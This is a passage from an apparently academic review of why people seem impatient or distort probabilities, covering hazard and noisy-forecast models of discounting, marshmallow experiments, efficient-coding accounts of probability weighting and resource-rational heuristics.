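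Choices reveal only the difference between a person's discount rate and the reward's growth rate, so slow growth looks the same as steep discounting. Food that rots has a negative growth rate, so people should seem more impatient about it than about money even if they discount both equally. Waiting can also mean giving up other rewards. A bird that watches one bush can't feed at another, and over a few minutes the food it misses matters far more than its risk of dying.

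Uncertain growth has a similar effect on anyone who dislikes risk. Suppose an investment grows by 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 30%. For someone with moderate risk aversion (a coefficient of 2 in the standard formula), the uncertainty is as bad as losing 9 percentage points of growth. To her, the investment is equivalent to one that shrinks by 1% a year for certain, so she should sell it even if she is perfectly patient.

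Poverty can make people look extremely impatient without changing how they discount. Tannira and Bettencourt assume that a household gets no benefit from spending until it has reached a subsistence level. In the simplest version of their formula, the return it needs before it will save is

required return = discount rate + planned growth in spending × c/(c − m)

where c is what it spends and m is the subsistence level. Take a discount rate of 2% and spending that grows by 1% a year. A rich household will save at an interest rate of 3%. A household that spends 5% more than it needs to survive has c/(c − m) = 21, so it requires 23%. An economist who estimated its discount rate from the loans and savings accounts it turned down would get a figure many times too high.

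These mechanisms are plausible, but several don't apply to the experiments that produced the puzzle. A promised $50 doesn't rot or fluctuate, and people can do other things while they wait for it. Opportunity cost, a good explanation of impatience in a foraging bird, is therefore a poor explanation of a person's impatience about a payment due next year. Tannira and Bettencourt themselves call for experiments that vary the growth of rewards separately from the hazards.

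Mortality matters for slow decisions such as retirement. In one model, workers' wages have almost stopped growing by their mid-sixties, so a 0.7% yearly risk of death is enough to make retiring worthwhile. The real risk at that age is higher, and using it in the model would make the simulated workers retire earlier than Americans do.

### Marshmallows and broken promises

The best-known experiment that changes a hazard comes from *Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013), with 28 children between three and a half and almost six years old. Each child began an art project with an adult, who offered some worn crayons but said she could fetch a much better set if the child waited. After two and a half minutes she returned with either the new supplies or an apology that there weren't any. She then did the same with stickers. She kept both promises to half the children and broke both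 to the other half.

She then put a marshmallow in front of the child, promised a second one if the first was still there when she returned, and left for up to 15 minutes. Children who had dealt with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes on average, and nine of the 14 waited the full 15 minutes. Those who had dealt with the unreliable adult waited three minutes on average, and only one of the 14 waited the full time. The true difference in waiting times may be larger, because the experiment stopped while many of the reliable adult's group were still waiting.

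Kidd and her colleagues checked whether disappointment had put the second group in a bad mood, and found no systematic difference in how much the children smiled or fidgeted or how content they looked. The difference in waiting is hard to explain if waiting depends only on self-control, since the children were assigned to the two groups at random. But 28 children is a small sample, and we can learn little about lifelong differences in impatience from a few minutes with one adult. The researchers point out that an unreliable world might help explain why children who wait longer tend to do better later, but their experiment doesn't test that. The field evidence they cite is the psychologist Walter Mischel's 1961 finding that children with absent fathers more often choose smaller, immediate rewards, but those children may differ from others in many ways besides how much they trust promises.

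Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, used a similar design with 75 three- and four-year-olds and found a smaller effect. Children waited 734 seconds on average after the adult had kept her promises and 535 seconds after she had broken them, a difference of about 200 seconds, compared with 540 in the earlier study. The share who waited the full 15 minutes fell from 72% to 40%.

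A third group met an adult who said she didn't want the child to have the best supplies because she was saving them for herself, and then brought the child a different set anyway. These children waited only 394 seconds, although the adult had brought something both times. With 25 children in each group, we can't be sure they really waited less than the children whose adult broke her promises. But they clearly waited less than the first group, so the children weren't just counting how often rewards turned up.

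Pesch and Koenig also asked the children to divide coins between the adult and a stranger. Children favoured the adult in 72% of trials if she had kept her promises, and in about half if she hadn't. Since this choice has nothing to do with whether a marshmallow will arrive, some children may have stopped waiting because they felt they owed her less, rather than because they doubted her. However, their ratings of how much they liked her were similar in all three groups.

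A promise can help children wait even when it doesn't come from the person with the treats. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, an online experiment with five- and six-year-olds, children waited longer when a partner promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure. The hazard here was that the partner, another child, might give in.

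### Is it time to give up?

Children in these experiments don't know how long the adult will be gone. The woman with the gym membership got good news each period she saw that the gym was still open. A child who sees an empty doorway learns only that nobody has come yet, and what that implies depends on how long such waits usually last. McGuire and Kable's *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers’ willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* starts from this observation.

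*The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* describes a version of the task in which a worthless token appears on a screen and becomes worth 10 cents after a random delay. The participant can sell the token at any time, and she gets a new one two seconds later. Each block lasts seven minutes, and she keeps what she earns.

Two invented sets of delays show why the same person should wait in one setting and give up in another. Suppose first that a token is equally likely to mature at any time from 0 to 20 seconds. The longer she has waited, the less time is left, so she should never give up. She earns 50 cents a minute if she always waits and about 32 if she sells unmatured tokens after ten seconds. Now suppose that half the tokens mature after 5 seconds and the other half after 60. A token that hasn't matured by the sixth second has almost a minute to go. She earns about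 43 cents a minute if she sells such tokens straight away and 17 if she waits for them.

In *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience* (2012), McGuire and Kable compared conditions that required high or low persistence but were matched for reward rate. With experience, participants' willingness to wait shifted in the direction each condition required. The later *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* compared an environment with evenly spread delays to one with a few very long delays. At any given moment, participants were about three times as likely to quit in the second environment. But that environment also paid more per minute, so waiting meant giving up more money, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the delay pattern.

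Giving up halfway can therefore be sensible even for someone who intended to wait, and the same may be true of a child who eats the marshmallow after three minutes. This supports Dasgupta and Maskin's suggestion that uncertainty about *when* a reward will come matters as much as uncertainty about *whether* it will. However, participants learned the pattern from many tokens, with delays of seconds. Nobody gets that kind of practice with pensions, and good timing in this task doesn't explain why Thaler's participants wanted so much money to wait a year.

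### Discounting from poor foresight

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) offers an explanation of discounting that doesn't require any hazard. In its model, people care about the future as much as the present but can't forecast it well. One of its examples is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance, thinks it is small and stays on course, then hits it and finds that it is large. She cared about the damage even though it was a few seconds away, but she misjudged the pothole's size.

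Suppose a reward at delay t is really worth u to someone. She imagines it and gets a noisy impression s, which is right on average. The error in s has variance qt, so it grows steadily with the delay. She also knows that rewards of this kind are worth 0 on average, with variance v. The best estimate combines the impression and the average, and weights each by one over its variance:

estimate = s × (1/qt) / (1/qt + 1/v) = s / (1 + (q/v)t)

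Since s equals u on average, her average estimate is u/(1 + αt), where α = q/v. Sozou derived the same hyperbola from unknown hazards, but here α measures how noisy her forecasts are compared with how much rewards vary. Someone who watched her choices would think she discounted hyperbolically.

The apparent discount rate falls with delay whenever the variance of the noise grows at a constant or slowing pace. The discount rate stays constant only if the variance grows exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider unrealistic.

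The assumption that the average reward is worth 0 matters more. Suppose the average is 1 and α is 0.1 per week. From ten weeks away, a reward worth 3 looks worth 2, which is ordinary discounting. But a reward worth 0.5 looks worth 0.75, so distance makes it *more* attractive. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the average is usually close to 0, for instance because good and bad events are both common, or because people compare each event with what else they could be doing. This is reasonable for life in general but less convincing for an experiment in which every option is a sum of money. A participant who has seen a few of the options should expect a positive amount, and so should overvalue small delayed payments.

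Preference reversals follow too. Suppose α = 0.1 per day and she must choose between a reward worth 10 and one worth 12 that comes five days later. Thirty days before the first reward, her estimates of the two average 2.50 and 2.67, so she tends to favour the later one. On the day itself, she can see that the first is worth 10, but her estimate of the second still averages only 8, so she tends to take the first. Because she is perfectly patient, doing so loses her 2 units of value. She wouldn't have wanted to commit herself in advance, because she expected to see the options more clearly later. Her method isn't bad on average, because it also keeps her from waiting for rewards she has overestimated.

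Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, let people reduce the noise by thinking harder. They assume that people process more information about larger rewards and less about distant ones. The noise is then smaller for larger rewards, and the apparent discount rate becomes

k = 1/(β|r|)

where r is the size of the reward and β measures how strongly it motivates people to think. With β = 0.5 and time in days, $100 loses half its value over 50 days but $1,000 loses only 9%. People do discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, which psychologists call the magnitude effect.

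This part of the result is close to an assumption, because Gershman and Bhui chose the link between reward size and information processing that produces it. The better test is a side effect. If people think harder about large rewards, their choices about them should also be less erratic. Gershman and Bhui found this pattern in three sets of data:

- In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 1,382 people each named the sum in a month that would match an immediate amount between $20 and $2,000. Their discount rates were lower and less variable for larger amounts. When people had to justify their answers in writing, both the rates and their variability fell, especially for small amounts. That makes sense if people were already thinking hard about the large ones.
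- In answers by 1,284 Mexican students to 27 choices each, larger rewards again led to lower discounting and more consistent choices. Gershman and Bhui's model has only two free parameters, and it beat all the hyperbolic models they compared it with.
- In their own online experiment with 221 people, they changed how much the delayed rewards varied. This weakened the link between size and consistency but not the link between size and patience, as they had predicted. But a more flexible hyperbolic model fitted these choices best.

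All the payments were hypothetical. The model also fails for losses. It implies that people should always prefer to postpone a loss, but many prefer to get it over with, perhaps because they dread the wait.

### Telling danger from short sight

The two explanations lead to the same curve but make different predictions about what would change it:

| Change | Unknown hazard | Noisy forecast |
|---|---|---|
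| The person who made the promise proves reliable | More patience | No change |
| The chooser has more time to think | No change | More patience |
| The chooser gains experience | More or less patience, depending on what she learns | More patience |
| The reward is larger | No change, unless large promises are safer | More patience, if she thinks harder about it |
| The dates come closer | She keeps to her plan | She often switches to the sooner reward |

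The experiments with unreliable adults support the hazard explanation. A second marshmallow is just as easy to imagine whoever promises it, so poor foresight can't explain why children wait less for an unreliable adult. Gabaix and Laibson suggest testing the explanation more directly by asking people how likely they think a delayed payment is to arrive.

Other evidence supports the view that people discount the future because they foresee it poorly. Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova asked people to divide a task between now and later, and those who first had an hour to think about it chose more patiently. The extra hour gave them no more reason to trust the experimenter. According to Gabaix and Laibson, monkeys seem to discount at 10% a second when they choose between rewards in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same delays are part of a foraging game. People who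 score higher on intelligence tests also discount less, but this is weaker evidence because they may also lead safer lives.

Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, tested the role of noise more directly. Participants chose between food-delivery vouchers valid on different dates, or between hypothetical sums of money, and then said how sure they were that their answers reflected what the later payment was worth to them. Impatience fell five times as much with delay in answers people were unsure of as in answers they were certain about. Enke and Graeber then made some choices harder by making people solve a maths problem to work out the details. People became less sure, and their choices became more hyperbolic. Hazards can't explain this, because a maths problem doesn't make a payment less likely to arrive.

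But the results don't fit Gabaix and Laibson's model well either. In their model, more noise means steeper discounting at every delay. In Enke and Graeber's data, unsure people were more impatient than others over short delays and less impatient over very long ones, as if they treated all delays as roughly the same. Enke and Graeber conclude that people struggle to work out how much a delay should matter, whereas Gabaix and Laibson put the noise in the value of the reward. Enke and Graeber's account also explains why, as Read found, people seem more impatient when an experimenter splits a long wait into shorter ones, and it fits the finding that people choose in similar ways in tasks that involve no delay.

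People tend to be more impatient about a wait that starts today than about an equally long wait that starts later, and this pattern was unrelated to how sure they were. Halevy showed that distrust could explain it, but temptation could too. To detect temptation, Gabaix and Laibson suggest looking at people with experience, because someone who has learned that she gives in should start to restrict her own choices, for example by deleting a game from her tablet.

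## Does efficient coding explain why people distort probabilities?

Gabaix and Laibson trace steep discounting to noisy forecasts of future rewards, and several researchers explain probability weighting in a similar way. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, students treated a 5% chance as if it were about 13%. They could all read the number, but to use it they needed some internal sense of how large a 5% chance is. If that sense is noisy, a person's best guess can be too high on average.

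Neuroscientists have a related idea called efficient coding, which says that a brain with limited precision should use it where it helps most. For probabilities, this usually means that people should be best at telling apart the ones they encounter most often. There is good evidence that noise distorts how people use probabilities, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether the brain's coding is efficient in this sense.

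### How a noisy signal leads to a biased guess

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, set out a model general enough to include most of the others. A person sees a probability p, and her brain turns it into a signal

m = F(p) + ε

F maps each probability onto an internal scale, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. If she sees 5% ten times, she gets ten slightly different signals.

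She can tell two nearby probabilities apart more easily where F is steep, because they are far apart on the internal scale and noise rarely makes her confuse them. Her encoding precision at p is the slope of F at p divided by σ, and its square is the Fisher information, J(p). If the internal scale has a fixed length, encoding some probabilities more precisely means encoding others less precisely.

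She then decodes the signal by using Bayes' rule to combine it with her prior, which is her belief about how common each probability is. This gives the chance that each probability produced the signal. Her estimate is the average of the probabilities, weighted by these chances. It has the smallest possible squared error on average, but it is biased, so if she sees 5% many times, her estimates don't average 5%.

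Tong and colleagues prove that when the noise is small, the bias has three parts:

Bias(p) ≈ A₁ · sign(½ − p)/√J + (1 − A₂) · (1/J)′ + (1 − A₃) · (1/J) · (log prior)′

A prime denotes a derivative with respect to p, and sign(½ − p) is +1 below one half and −1 above it. The three A's are positive and depend on p. When the distance from the ends of the internal scale is large relative to the noise, the A's shrink to zero, which removes the first part and leaves the other two at full size.

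The first part is regression away from the boundaries. No probability is below 0 or above 1, so estimates near either end tend to err inwards. If F is a straight line, the noise is 5 percentage points and all probabilities are equally common, the decision maker will on average estimate a 0% chance as about 4.5%.

The next part is repulsion from finely coded regions. Since 1/J is small where precision is high, it grows as p moves away from such a region, and the estimate drifts away from the region too. The last part is attraction to common values, which is strongest where precision is poor, because a person with an imprecise signal should rely more on what she already expects.

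### The log-odds scale

Many researchers assume that the internal scale is the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)). This is 0 at 50%, about −2.9 at 5% and −4.6 at 1%. The step from 1% to 2% covers 0.70 on this scale, compared with only 0.04 for the step from 50% to 51%.

Tong and colleagues suggest a reason the brain might use such a scale. People judge amounts by their ratios, so 5 dots and 10 dots seem as different as 50 and 100. This suggests that the brain stores the logarithm of an amount. If it stores the logarithms of the number of winning cases and the number of losing cases, the difference between them is the log-odds.

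On this scale, precision is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50%, 21 at 5% and 101 at 1%. The scale has no ends, since 0% and 100% lie infinitely far away, so boundary regression disappears. Repulsion depends on 1/J = σ²p²(1 − p)², which changes at the rate

2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

If all probabilities are equally common, there is no attraction, so this is the whole bias. People then overestimate probabilities below one half and underestimate those above it, which makes the weighting curve an inverse S.

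This happens because noise that is symmetric on the internal scale is lopsided in probabilities. If σ is 0.5, a signal one standard deviation too low turns 5% into 3.1%, while a signal one standard deviation too high turns it into 8.0%, which is a bigger error. Decoding adds to the bias. The stretch from 5% to 8% is as long on the internal scale as the stretch from 3.1% to 5%, but it contains more of the probabilities that might have produced the signal. A person whose signal points to exactly 5% should therefore guess 6.8%.

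Efficient coding adds a condition, that precision should be proportional to how common each probability is. With log-odds coding, the prior would then be proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), apart from some rounding at the ends to keep its total finite. Its logarithm changes at the rate −(1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)), and multiplying by 1/J gives an attraction of

−σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

That cancels exactly half of the repulsion, so the curve keeps its shape but the distortion is half as large. The same cancellation happens on any scale, as long as precision is proportional to the prior. On average, a person with an efficient code will misjudge probabilities away from the common values, even though her prior favours them.

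With σ = 0.5, the formula gives these average estimates:

| True chance | Precision × σ | Estimate, all probabilities equally common | Estimate, prior matches precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 21 | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| 25% | 5.3 | 29.7% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 5.3 | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 95% | 21 | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| 99% | 101 | 98.5% | 98.8% |

These estimates cross the true values at 50%, but Tversky and Kahneman's curve crosses at about one third. With log-odds coding, a prior proportional to e^(−3p) would move the crossing to one third, but it would make probabilities near 0 about twenty times as common as those near 1.

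The other problem is that the explanation requires a lot of noise. If all probabilities are equally common, σ has to be about 1 to turn 5% into 13% or 14%. With that much noise, a signal one standard deviation off would make a 50% chance look like 27% or 73%. People don't misread a printed "50%" that badly. With a prior that peaks in the middle, less noise would produce the same distortion. But the noise more likely comes from judging how much a 50% chance should matter to a decision than from reading the number. Enke and Graeber reached a similar conclusion about delays.

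### Other explanations of the curve

Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020), in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, also use log-odds, but assume that the internal scale has a fixed length. In their model, the brain chooses which range of log-odds to fit onto the scale and treats any value outside that range as if it were at the edge. Their example is the frequency of letters in English, which runs from about 13% for *e* to 0.13% for *z*. This range covers about 4.7 units of log-odds, compared with 9.2 for the range from 1% to 99%, so someone who judges only letter frequencies can spread them further apart on the scale and confuse them less. The brain also pulls each value towards a single anchor, most strongly around 50%, where it is least certain.

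Zhang and colleagues had 75 people price lotteries and also judge the share of black or white dots in a display, with the same 11 probabilities in both tasks. They compared 12 models, covering every combination of three internal scales, a limited or unlimited range, and two ways of allowing for uncertainty. Their own model fitted best in both tasks. But people differed a lot, and about 10% showed the reverse of the usual pattern, underweighting small probabilities and overweighting large ones.

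*On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) proposes that the coding itself depends on experience. In its model, a number of on-off units respond to each probability, and the signal is how many of them switch on. The best coding rule maximises mutual information, the average amount the signal reveals about p, and this makes precision proportional to the prior. Someone who usually sees chances of 45% to 55% should then tell 50% from 51% more easily than someone who usually sees long shots. On this account, people show an inverse S if extreme probabilities are common in their experience, and the curve should change when their experience does.

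Another explanation is that people's noisy estimates of probabilities are pushed away from the boundaries at 0 and 1. Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff (2025), in *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions in Noisy Inference*, tested this by adding boundaries. They told participants which range each probability lay in, so that 50% became a boundary in one experiment, and 34% and 66% in two others. People valued chances just below a new boundary less and chances just above it more. The weighting curve became two or three small inverse-S curves side by side, and the boundary at 50% shifted lottery valuations by about 15%. People also distorted probabilities more when the researchers increased the noise by presenting them as harder fractions.

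These results show that boundaries matter, but not that they explain the whole curve. In Tong and colleagues' model, someone who knows that a probability is below 50% gives values above 50% zero prior probability, which creates a boundary there too. Bedi and colleagues also found that people's answers varied less near boundaries, which they say rival models can't explain. But a log-odds scale also predicts less variation near 0 and 1, because precision is highest there. A drop in variation near an artificial boundary at 50% is better evidence for their account.

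Steiner and Stewart (2016), in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, start from the choice between options, whereas the explanations above start from how people perceive a single probability. Suppose two gambles each have a 50% chance of winning, and noise independently makes each one look like 40% or 60% with equal likelihood. A person's perception of each gamble is right on average. But if she picks whichever looks better, her pick will look like 60% three times out of four, so its apparent chance will average 55%. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. Steiner and Stewart prove that the best way to perceive options corrects for this by overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones.

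| Account | Why people show an inverse S | What should change the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Log-odds coding on a scale of limited length, with a pull towards one anchor | A task that uses a different range |
| Frydman and Jin | Extreme probabilities are common, so people code them precisely | New experience, which makes the curve steeper wherever probabilities have become common |
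| Boundaries alone | Errors near 0 and 1 can only go inwards | New boundaries or more noise |
| Steiner and Stewart | A correction for overvaluing the option one picks | Less noise in comparing options |
| Tong and colleagues | Repulsion from finely coded extremes | New experience, which pulls estimates towards whatever has become common |

The accounts overlap more than they appear to in the table. Tong and colleagues prove that when the noise is small and the range unlimited, Zhang and colleagues' model has the same bias as a log-odds code combined with a single-peaked prior. Efficient coding determines the prior by tying it to the precision. The accounts disagree mainly about where precision is highest and whether it follows experience.

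### Dots, prices and choices

Tong and colleagues estimated the coding and the prior at 200 points from 0 to 1, without assuming a shape for either. They compared this flexible version of their model with versions that assumed uniform precision, log-odds coding with limits at the ends, or precision matched to the prior.

Tong and colleagues started with 86 people, 75 of them participants of Zhang and colleagues, who had seen brief displays of 200 to 600 black and white dots and estimated the share of one colour. The flexible model fitted best, even after a penalty for its 403 parameters, and it also did best on held-out trials. The precision it recovered was U-shaped, with sharp peaks near 0 and 1. Uniform precision fitted poorly near the ends because it produced too much regression away from the boundaries. Log-odds coding with limits did nearly as well as the flexible model, so the data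 support a U shape but don't settle its exact form.

Tong and colleagues also argue that an inverse-S curve *implies* U-shaped precision. That claim is too strong because their argument leaves out the prior, and a prior that peaks in the middle can also raise low estimates and lower high ones. The comparison with uniform precision is more convincing, since that model fitted badly even though it could use any prior. People's answers also varied less at 50% than on either side, which a sharp peak in the prior explains but a single anchor doesn't.

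Tong and colleagues found U-shaped precision again in two sets of data about money. In the first, the same 75 people who had judged dots for Zhang and colleagues priced gambles by choosing between each gamble and a series of sure amounts. Tong and colleagues worked out from each price how much weight the person gave to the probability, and fitted the model to those weights. In the second, 153 people made 187,150 choices between gambles with two outcomes. The flexible model again did best in both, and uniform precision did worst among the choice models.

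The coding was similar in all three tasks, but the prior differed. It had a peak at 50% for the dots, a single peak for the prices, and a U shape for the choices. People may adjust their expectations to each task, but Tong and colleagues didn't ask them what they expected, so the fitted prior may also reflect whatever the rest of the model couldn't explain. Because the researchers could fit the prior freely, it's hard to say that people are using the right one.

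### Does the coding follow experience?

Frydman and Jin recruited 750 people online, each of whom priced 36 lotteries that paid $25 with some probability and nothing otherwise. The first 30 lotteries gave people experience with a range of probabilities, and the last six tested everyone on one common range, whatever range they had seen before. After applying preregistered exclusion rules, they analysed data from 532 people.

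On test lotteries with chances between 38% and 62%, people who had seen similar chances raised their price by $0.30 for each extra percentage point, while people who had seen extreme chances raised it by $0.18. On chances between 11% and 31%, people who had seen low chances raised their price by about $0.15 per point, and people who had seen intermediate chances raised it by about $0.05. The difference for high chances went in the same direction but was too small to be reliable, though it was reliable in a similar experiment with another 600 people.

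Frydman and Jin also had participants say how likely the next lottery's probability was to fall into each of ten ranges. After 15 lotteries, their answers reflected the probabilities they had seen. Those who expected more probabilities in a range also responded more strongly to differences within it, though the link was only weakly significant for intermediate and high probabilities. This is good evidence that probability weighting isn't a fixed feature of people's preferences.

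Frydman and Jin's experiment is weaker evidence about why people show an inverse S in the first place. Before the first lottery, participants on average expected intermediate probabilities more than extreme ones. If precision matched that prior, people would underweight small chances. Participants did value small chances of winning below their average payoff. Those used to low chances valued an 11% chance of $25 at about $2.30, when its average payoff is $2.75. The data show overweighting of small chances only after allowing for people's dislike of risk. Perhaps people meet extreme probabilities more often in life than they expect to in an experiment, but that would need separate evidence.

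The results also conflict with a fixed log-odds code. If the code stays the same while people come to expect chances near 50%, attraction toward 50% pulls 40% up and 60% down, so the curve should get flatter in the middle, but it got steeper in Frydman and Jin's experiment.

Tong and colleagues found the flattening when they showed 26 people displays in which the share of dots clustered around two values, one on each side of 50%. Each person did at least 740 such trials, and estimates moved towards both clusters. The recovered prior had peaks at both clusters, while precision stayed highest near 0 and 1. If precision had followed the new prior, estimates would have moved away from the clusters. A single anchor can't explain the result either, because it can't pull estimates towards two values.

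The flexible model fitted this experiment best under one way of scoring the answers and worst under another, and Tong and colleagues can't fully explain why. The conclusion about attraction doesn't depend on that ranking, because the pull towards both clusters is visible in people's raw answers. But the sample was small, at 26 people.

People distinguished common probabilities more sharply in Frydman and Jin's experiment but blurred them together in Tong and colleagues'. Tong and colleagues suggest that priors change quickly and coding slowly. That would explain their own result, but not why Frydman and Jin's participants changed their coding after 30 lotteries when Tong's had not after 740 displays.

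The tasks may explain the difference. Frydman and Jin showed the probability as a number and as a coloured bar, and asked participants to price the lottery. A participant could have compared each probability with others she remembered, so that 55% seemed high if most of those were lower. The psychologists Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed this process in 2006, and Frydman and Jin accept that their results support it too. It would make prices more sensitive to common probabilities even if perception stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the same people price lotteries and judge dots after seeing the same range of probabilities.

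### Optimal for what?

Each of these models is optimal in a different respect. In Tong and colleagues' model, the decoding is optimal because a person's estimate has the smallest average squared error given her code and her prior. This doesn't establish whether the code itself is good. Someone who wanted the single most likely value instead of the average would also give a different estimate. With log-odds coding, σ = 0.5 and all probabilities equally common, a signal that points to 5% should make her answer 5%, not the 6.8% that minimizes average squared error.

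The code in Frydman and Jin's model is also optimal, but it maximises information instead of money. Under their payment rule, the expected loss from misjudging p was $12.50 times the squared error, so being off by 10 percentage points lost a participant 12.5 cents on average. They calculated that the code that earned the most would produce similar weighting curves for people used to intermediate chances and people used to extreme ones. Their participants' curves did change with the chances they were used to, so they conclude that people were probably maximising information. This behaviour would be efficient at conveying information but would lose a little money, although a different assumption about the limits on coding might change the answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that people's distortions came close to maximising information within the limits of their internal scale.

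Even the best estimate can lead to a poor choice. Suppose the woman whose signal points to 5% has to choose between $6 for certain and a 5% chance of $100. Her estimate is 6.8%, so she takes the gamble, which has an expected value of $5. If all probabilities are equally common, this is the right policy for someone who has only the signal, because the gambles that produce it pay $6.80 on average. But she can also see the printed probability. Unlike a limit on eyesight, the noise behind her choice would mostly disappear if she multiplied 5% by $100.

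When a person chooses between two options using noisy estimates, her estimate of the one she picks will tend to be too high, even if her estimate of each is right on average. This is the winner's curse that Steiner and Stewart describe. A Bayesian with an accurate prior avoids it because she has already discounted signals that look too good. But if her prior is wrong, she may correct for errors she isn't making. This could happen when someone brings a prior formed in everyday life into a laboratory where chances of 1% and 99% are more common than she expects.

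Instead of modelling the estimate, Juechems et al. (2020) assume that people make random errors when they evaluate options or choose between them, and look for the probability function that earns the most on average. They note that the answer depends on what one assumes to be optimal. Herold and Netzer, in *Second Best Probability Weighting*, also treat the distortion as useful, and cite work by Gregory Besharov in which attempts to correct one of several interacting biases backfire. A person who learned to treat 5% as exactly 5%, but changed nothing else about how she chooses, might therefore make worse choices.

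## When is a heuristic the best a limited mind can do?

Working out what a 5% chance of $100 is worth takes a few seconds, but someone who did a similar calculation for every choice in her day, including which queue to join, would spend a lot of time on calculations that rarely changed what she chose. She might do better overall with a shortcut that is usually right.

Lieder and Griffiths state this idea as a formula. Suppose a person's brain can run a certain set of strategies. The resource-rational heuristic for her environment is the strategy h in that set with the highest value of

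E[u(result) | h] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ) | h]

The first term is how good the results of using h are for her, averaged over the situations she meets. The second is what she gives up on average by using it, which depends on how long the strategy takes (t), how much of her attention and memory it ties up (ρ), and what a unit of those resources would be worth to her elsewhere (λ).

The formula ranks only the strategies that a human brain can run. Lieder and Griffiths suggest, for example, that people can count and recall memories but can't apply Bayes' theorem directly. The ranking also depends on the environment, which nobody knows perfectly. They therefore add a weaker version of the formula, in which h only has to be the best strategy given what experience and evolution have taught the person about that environment.

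They extend Anderson's rational analysis to find such a strategy. Researchers first describe the problem and its ideal solution. They then assume a set of mental operations that could approximate that solution, how much of the mind's limited resources each operation uses, and how valuable a more accurate answer is. Next they find the way of using those operations that best balances accuracy against resource use, and compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, they revise the assumptions and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

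Researchers have a lot of freedom to revise their models, and critics object that a model with enough revisions can fit anything. But a researcher can also stop revising and conclude that people fall short. In one study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, and their mental steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

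The search for the best trade-off can also uncover heuristics that nobody had described. Lieder and his colleagues had a computer search for the best way to choose among several bets when looking at each payoff cost the equivalent of a cent and no payoff exceeded 25 cents. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the best strategy was to look only at what each bet paid for that outcome and take the first bet that paid about 16 cents or more. This strategy combines satisficing with Take The Best. In a later experiment, people used it often in the environments where it was the best strategy. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because the prediction was made before the experiment.

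### One memory is often enough

Suppose a woman sorts recycling into two bins. Items that look like the one in her hand belong in one bin 70% of the time and in the other 30%. She doesn't know which bin is more likely, but she can recall similar items one by one and remember where each belonged. Each memory is a sample from what she knows, and it points to the better bin 70% of the time. Recalling an item takes 1 unit of time, and dropping the one in her hand into a bin and picking up the next takes 10.

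If she guesses, she is right half the time. If she recalls one item and copies it, she picks the better bin with probability 0.7 and the worse one with probability 0.3, so she is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she recalls three and goes with the majority, she picks the better bin 78% of the time.

| Items recalled | Chance of being right | Time per item | Right answers per unit of time |
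|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 11 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 15 | 0.042 |

She does best by recalling one memory per item, even though she is then wrong 42% of the time and no amount of thought could bring that below 30%. Lieder and Griffiths' formula gives the same answer if λ, the value of her time, is set to 0.053 right answers per unit of time, the best rate she can achieve. Recalling one memory is then worth 0.58 − 11λ, which is about zero, while guessing and recalling three both have negative values.

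How many items she should recall depends on how long it takes to drop an item. If dropping one took less than 6.25 units, she should guess. If it took more than 33.5, she should recall more than one item, and at 100 units the best number is seven.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, did this calculation for choices of every difficulty, from coin flips to certainties. If all difficulties are equally common, one sample raises the chance of being right from 50% to 67%. Three samples raise it to 70%, and perfect knowledge would raise it only to 75%. Even when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Vul and colleagues think a ratio near ten is reasonable for laboratory experiments, in which a trial lasts a few seconds, but they admit this is speculation.

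One sample is best on average but not for every choice. Extra samples help most when the better option is right about 70% of the time, and the recycling example is close to that. If the woman lost as much for each wrongly sorted item as she earned for each right one, she should recall five samples.

People's guesses often look as if they came from very few samples. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best prediction from real baking times, but individual answers varied about as much as the plausible baking times themselves. If everyone had worked out the best prediction, their answers would have been much closer together.

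The guesses might also be scattered because each person has experience with only a few cakes. Vul and colleagues reply that when the same person guesses twice, the two guesses differ more the longer the time between them. That fits someone who forgets the old sample and draws a new one, and it is hard to explain if she has a fixed mistaken belief.

### Anchoring as stopping early

The woman at the recycling plant can recall similar items directly. For a harder question, a person may have to start with a rough answer and improve it. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman called the starting number an anchor and proposed that people adjust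 away from it, but not far enough.

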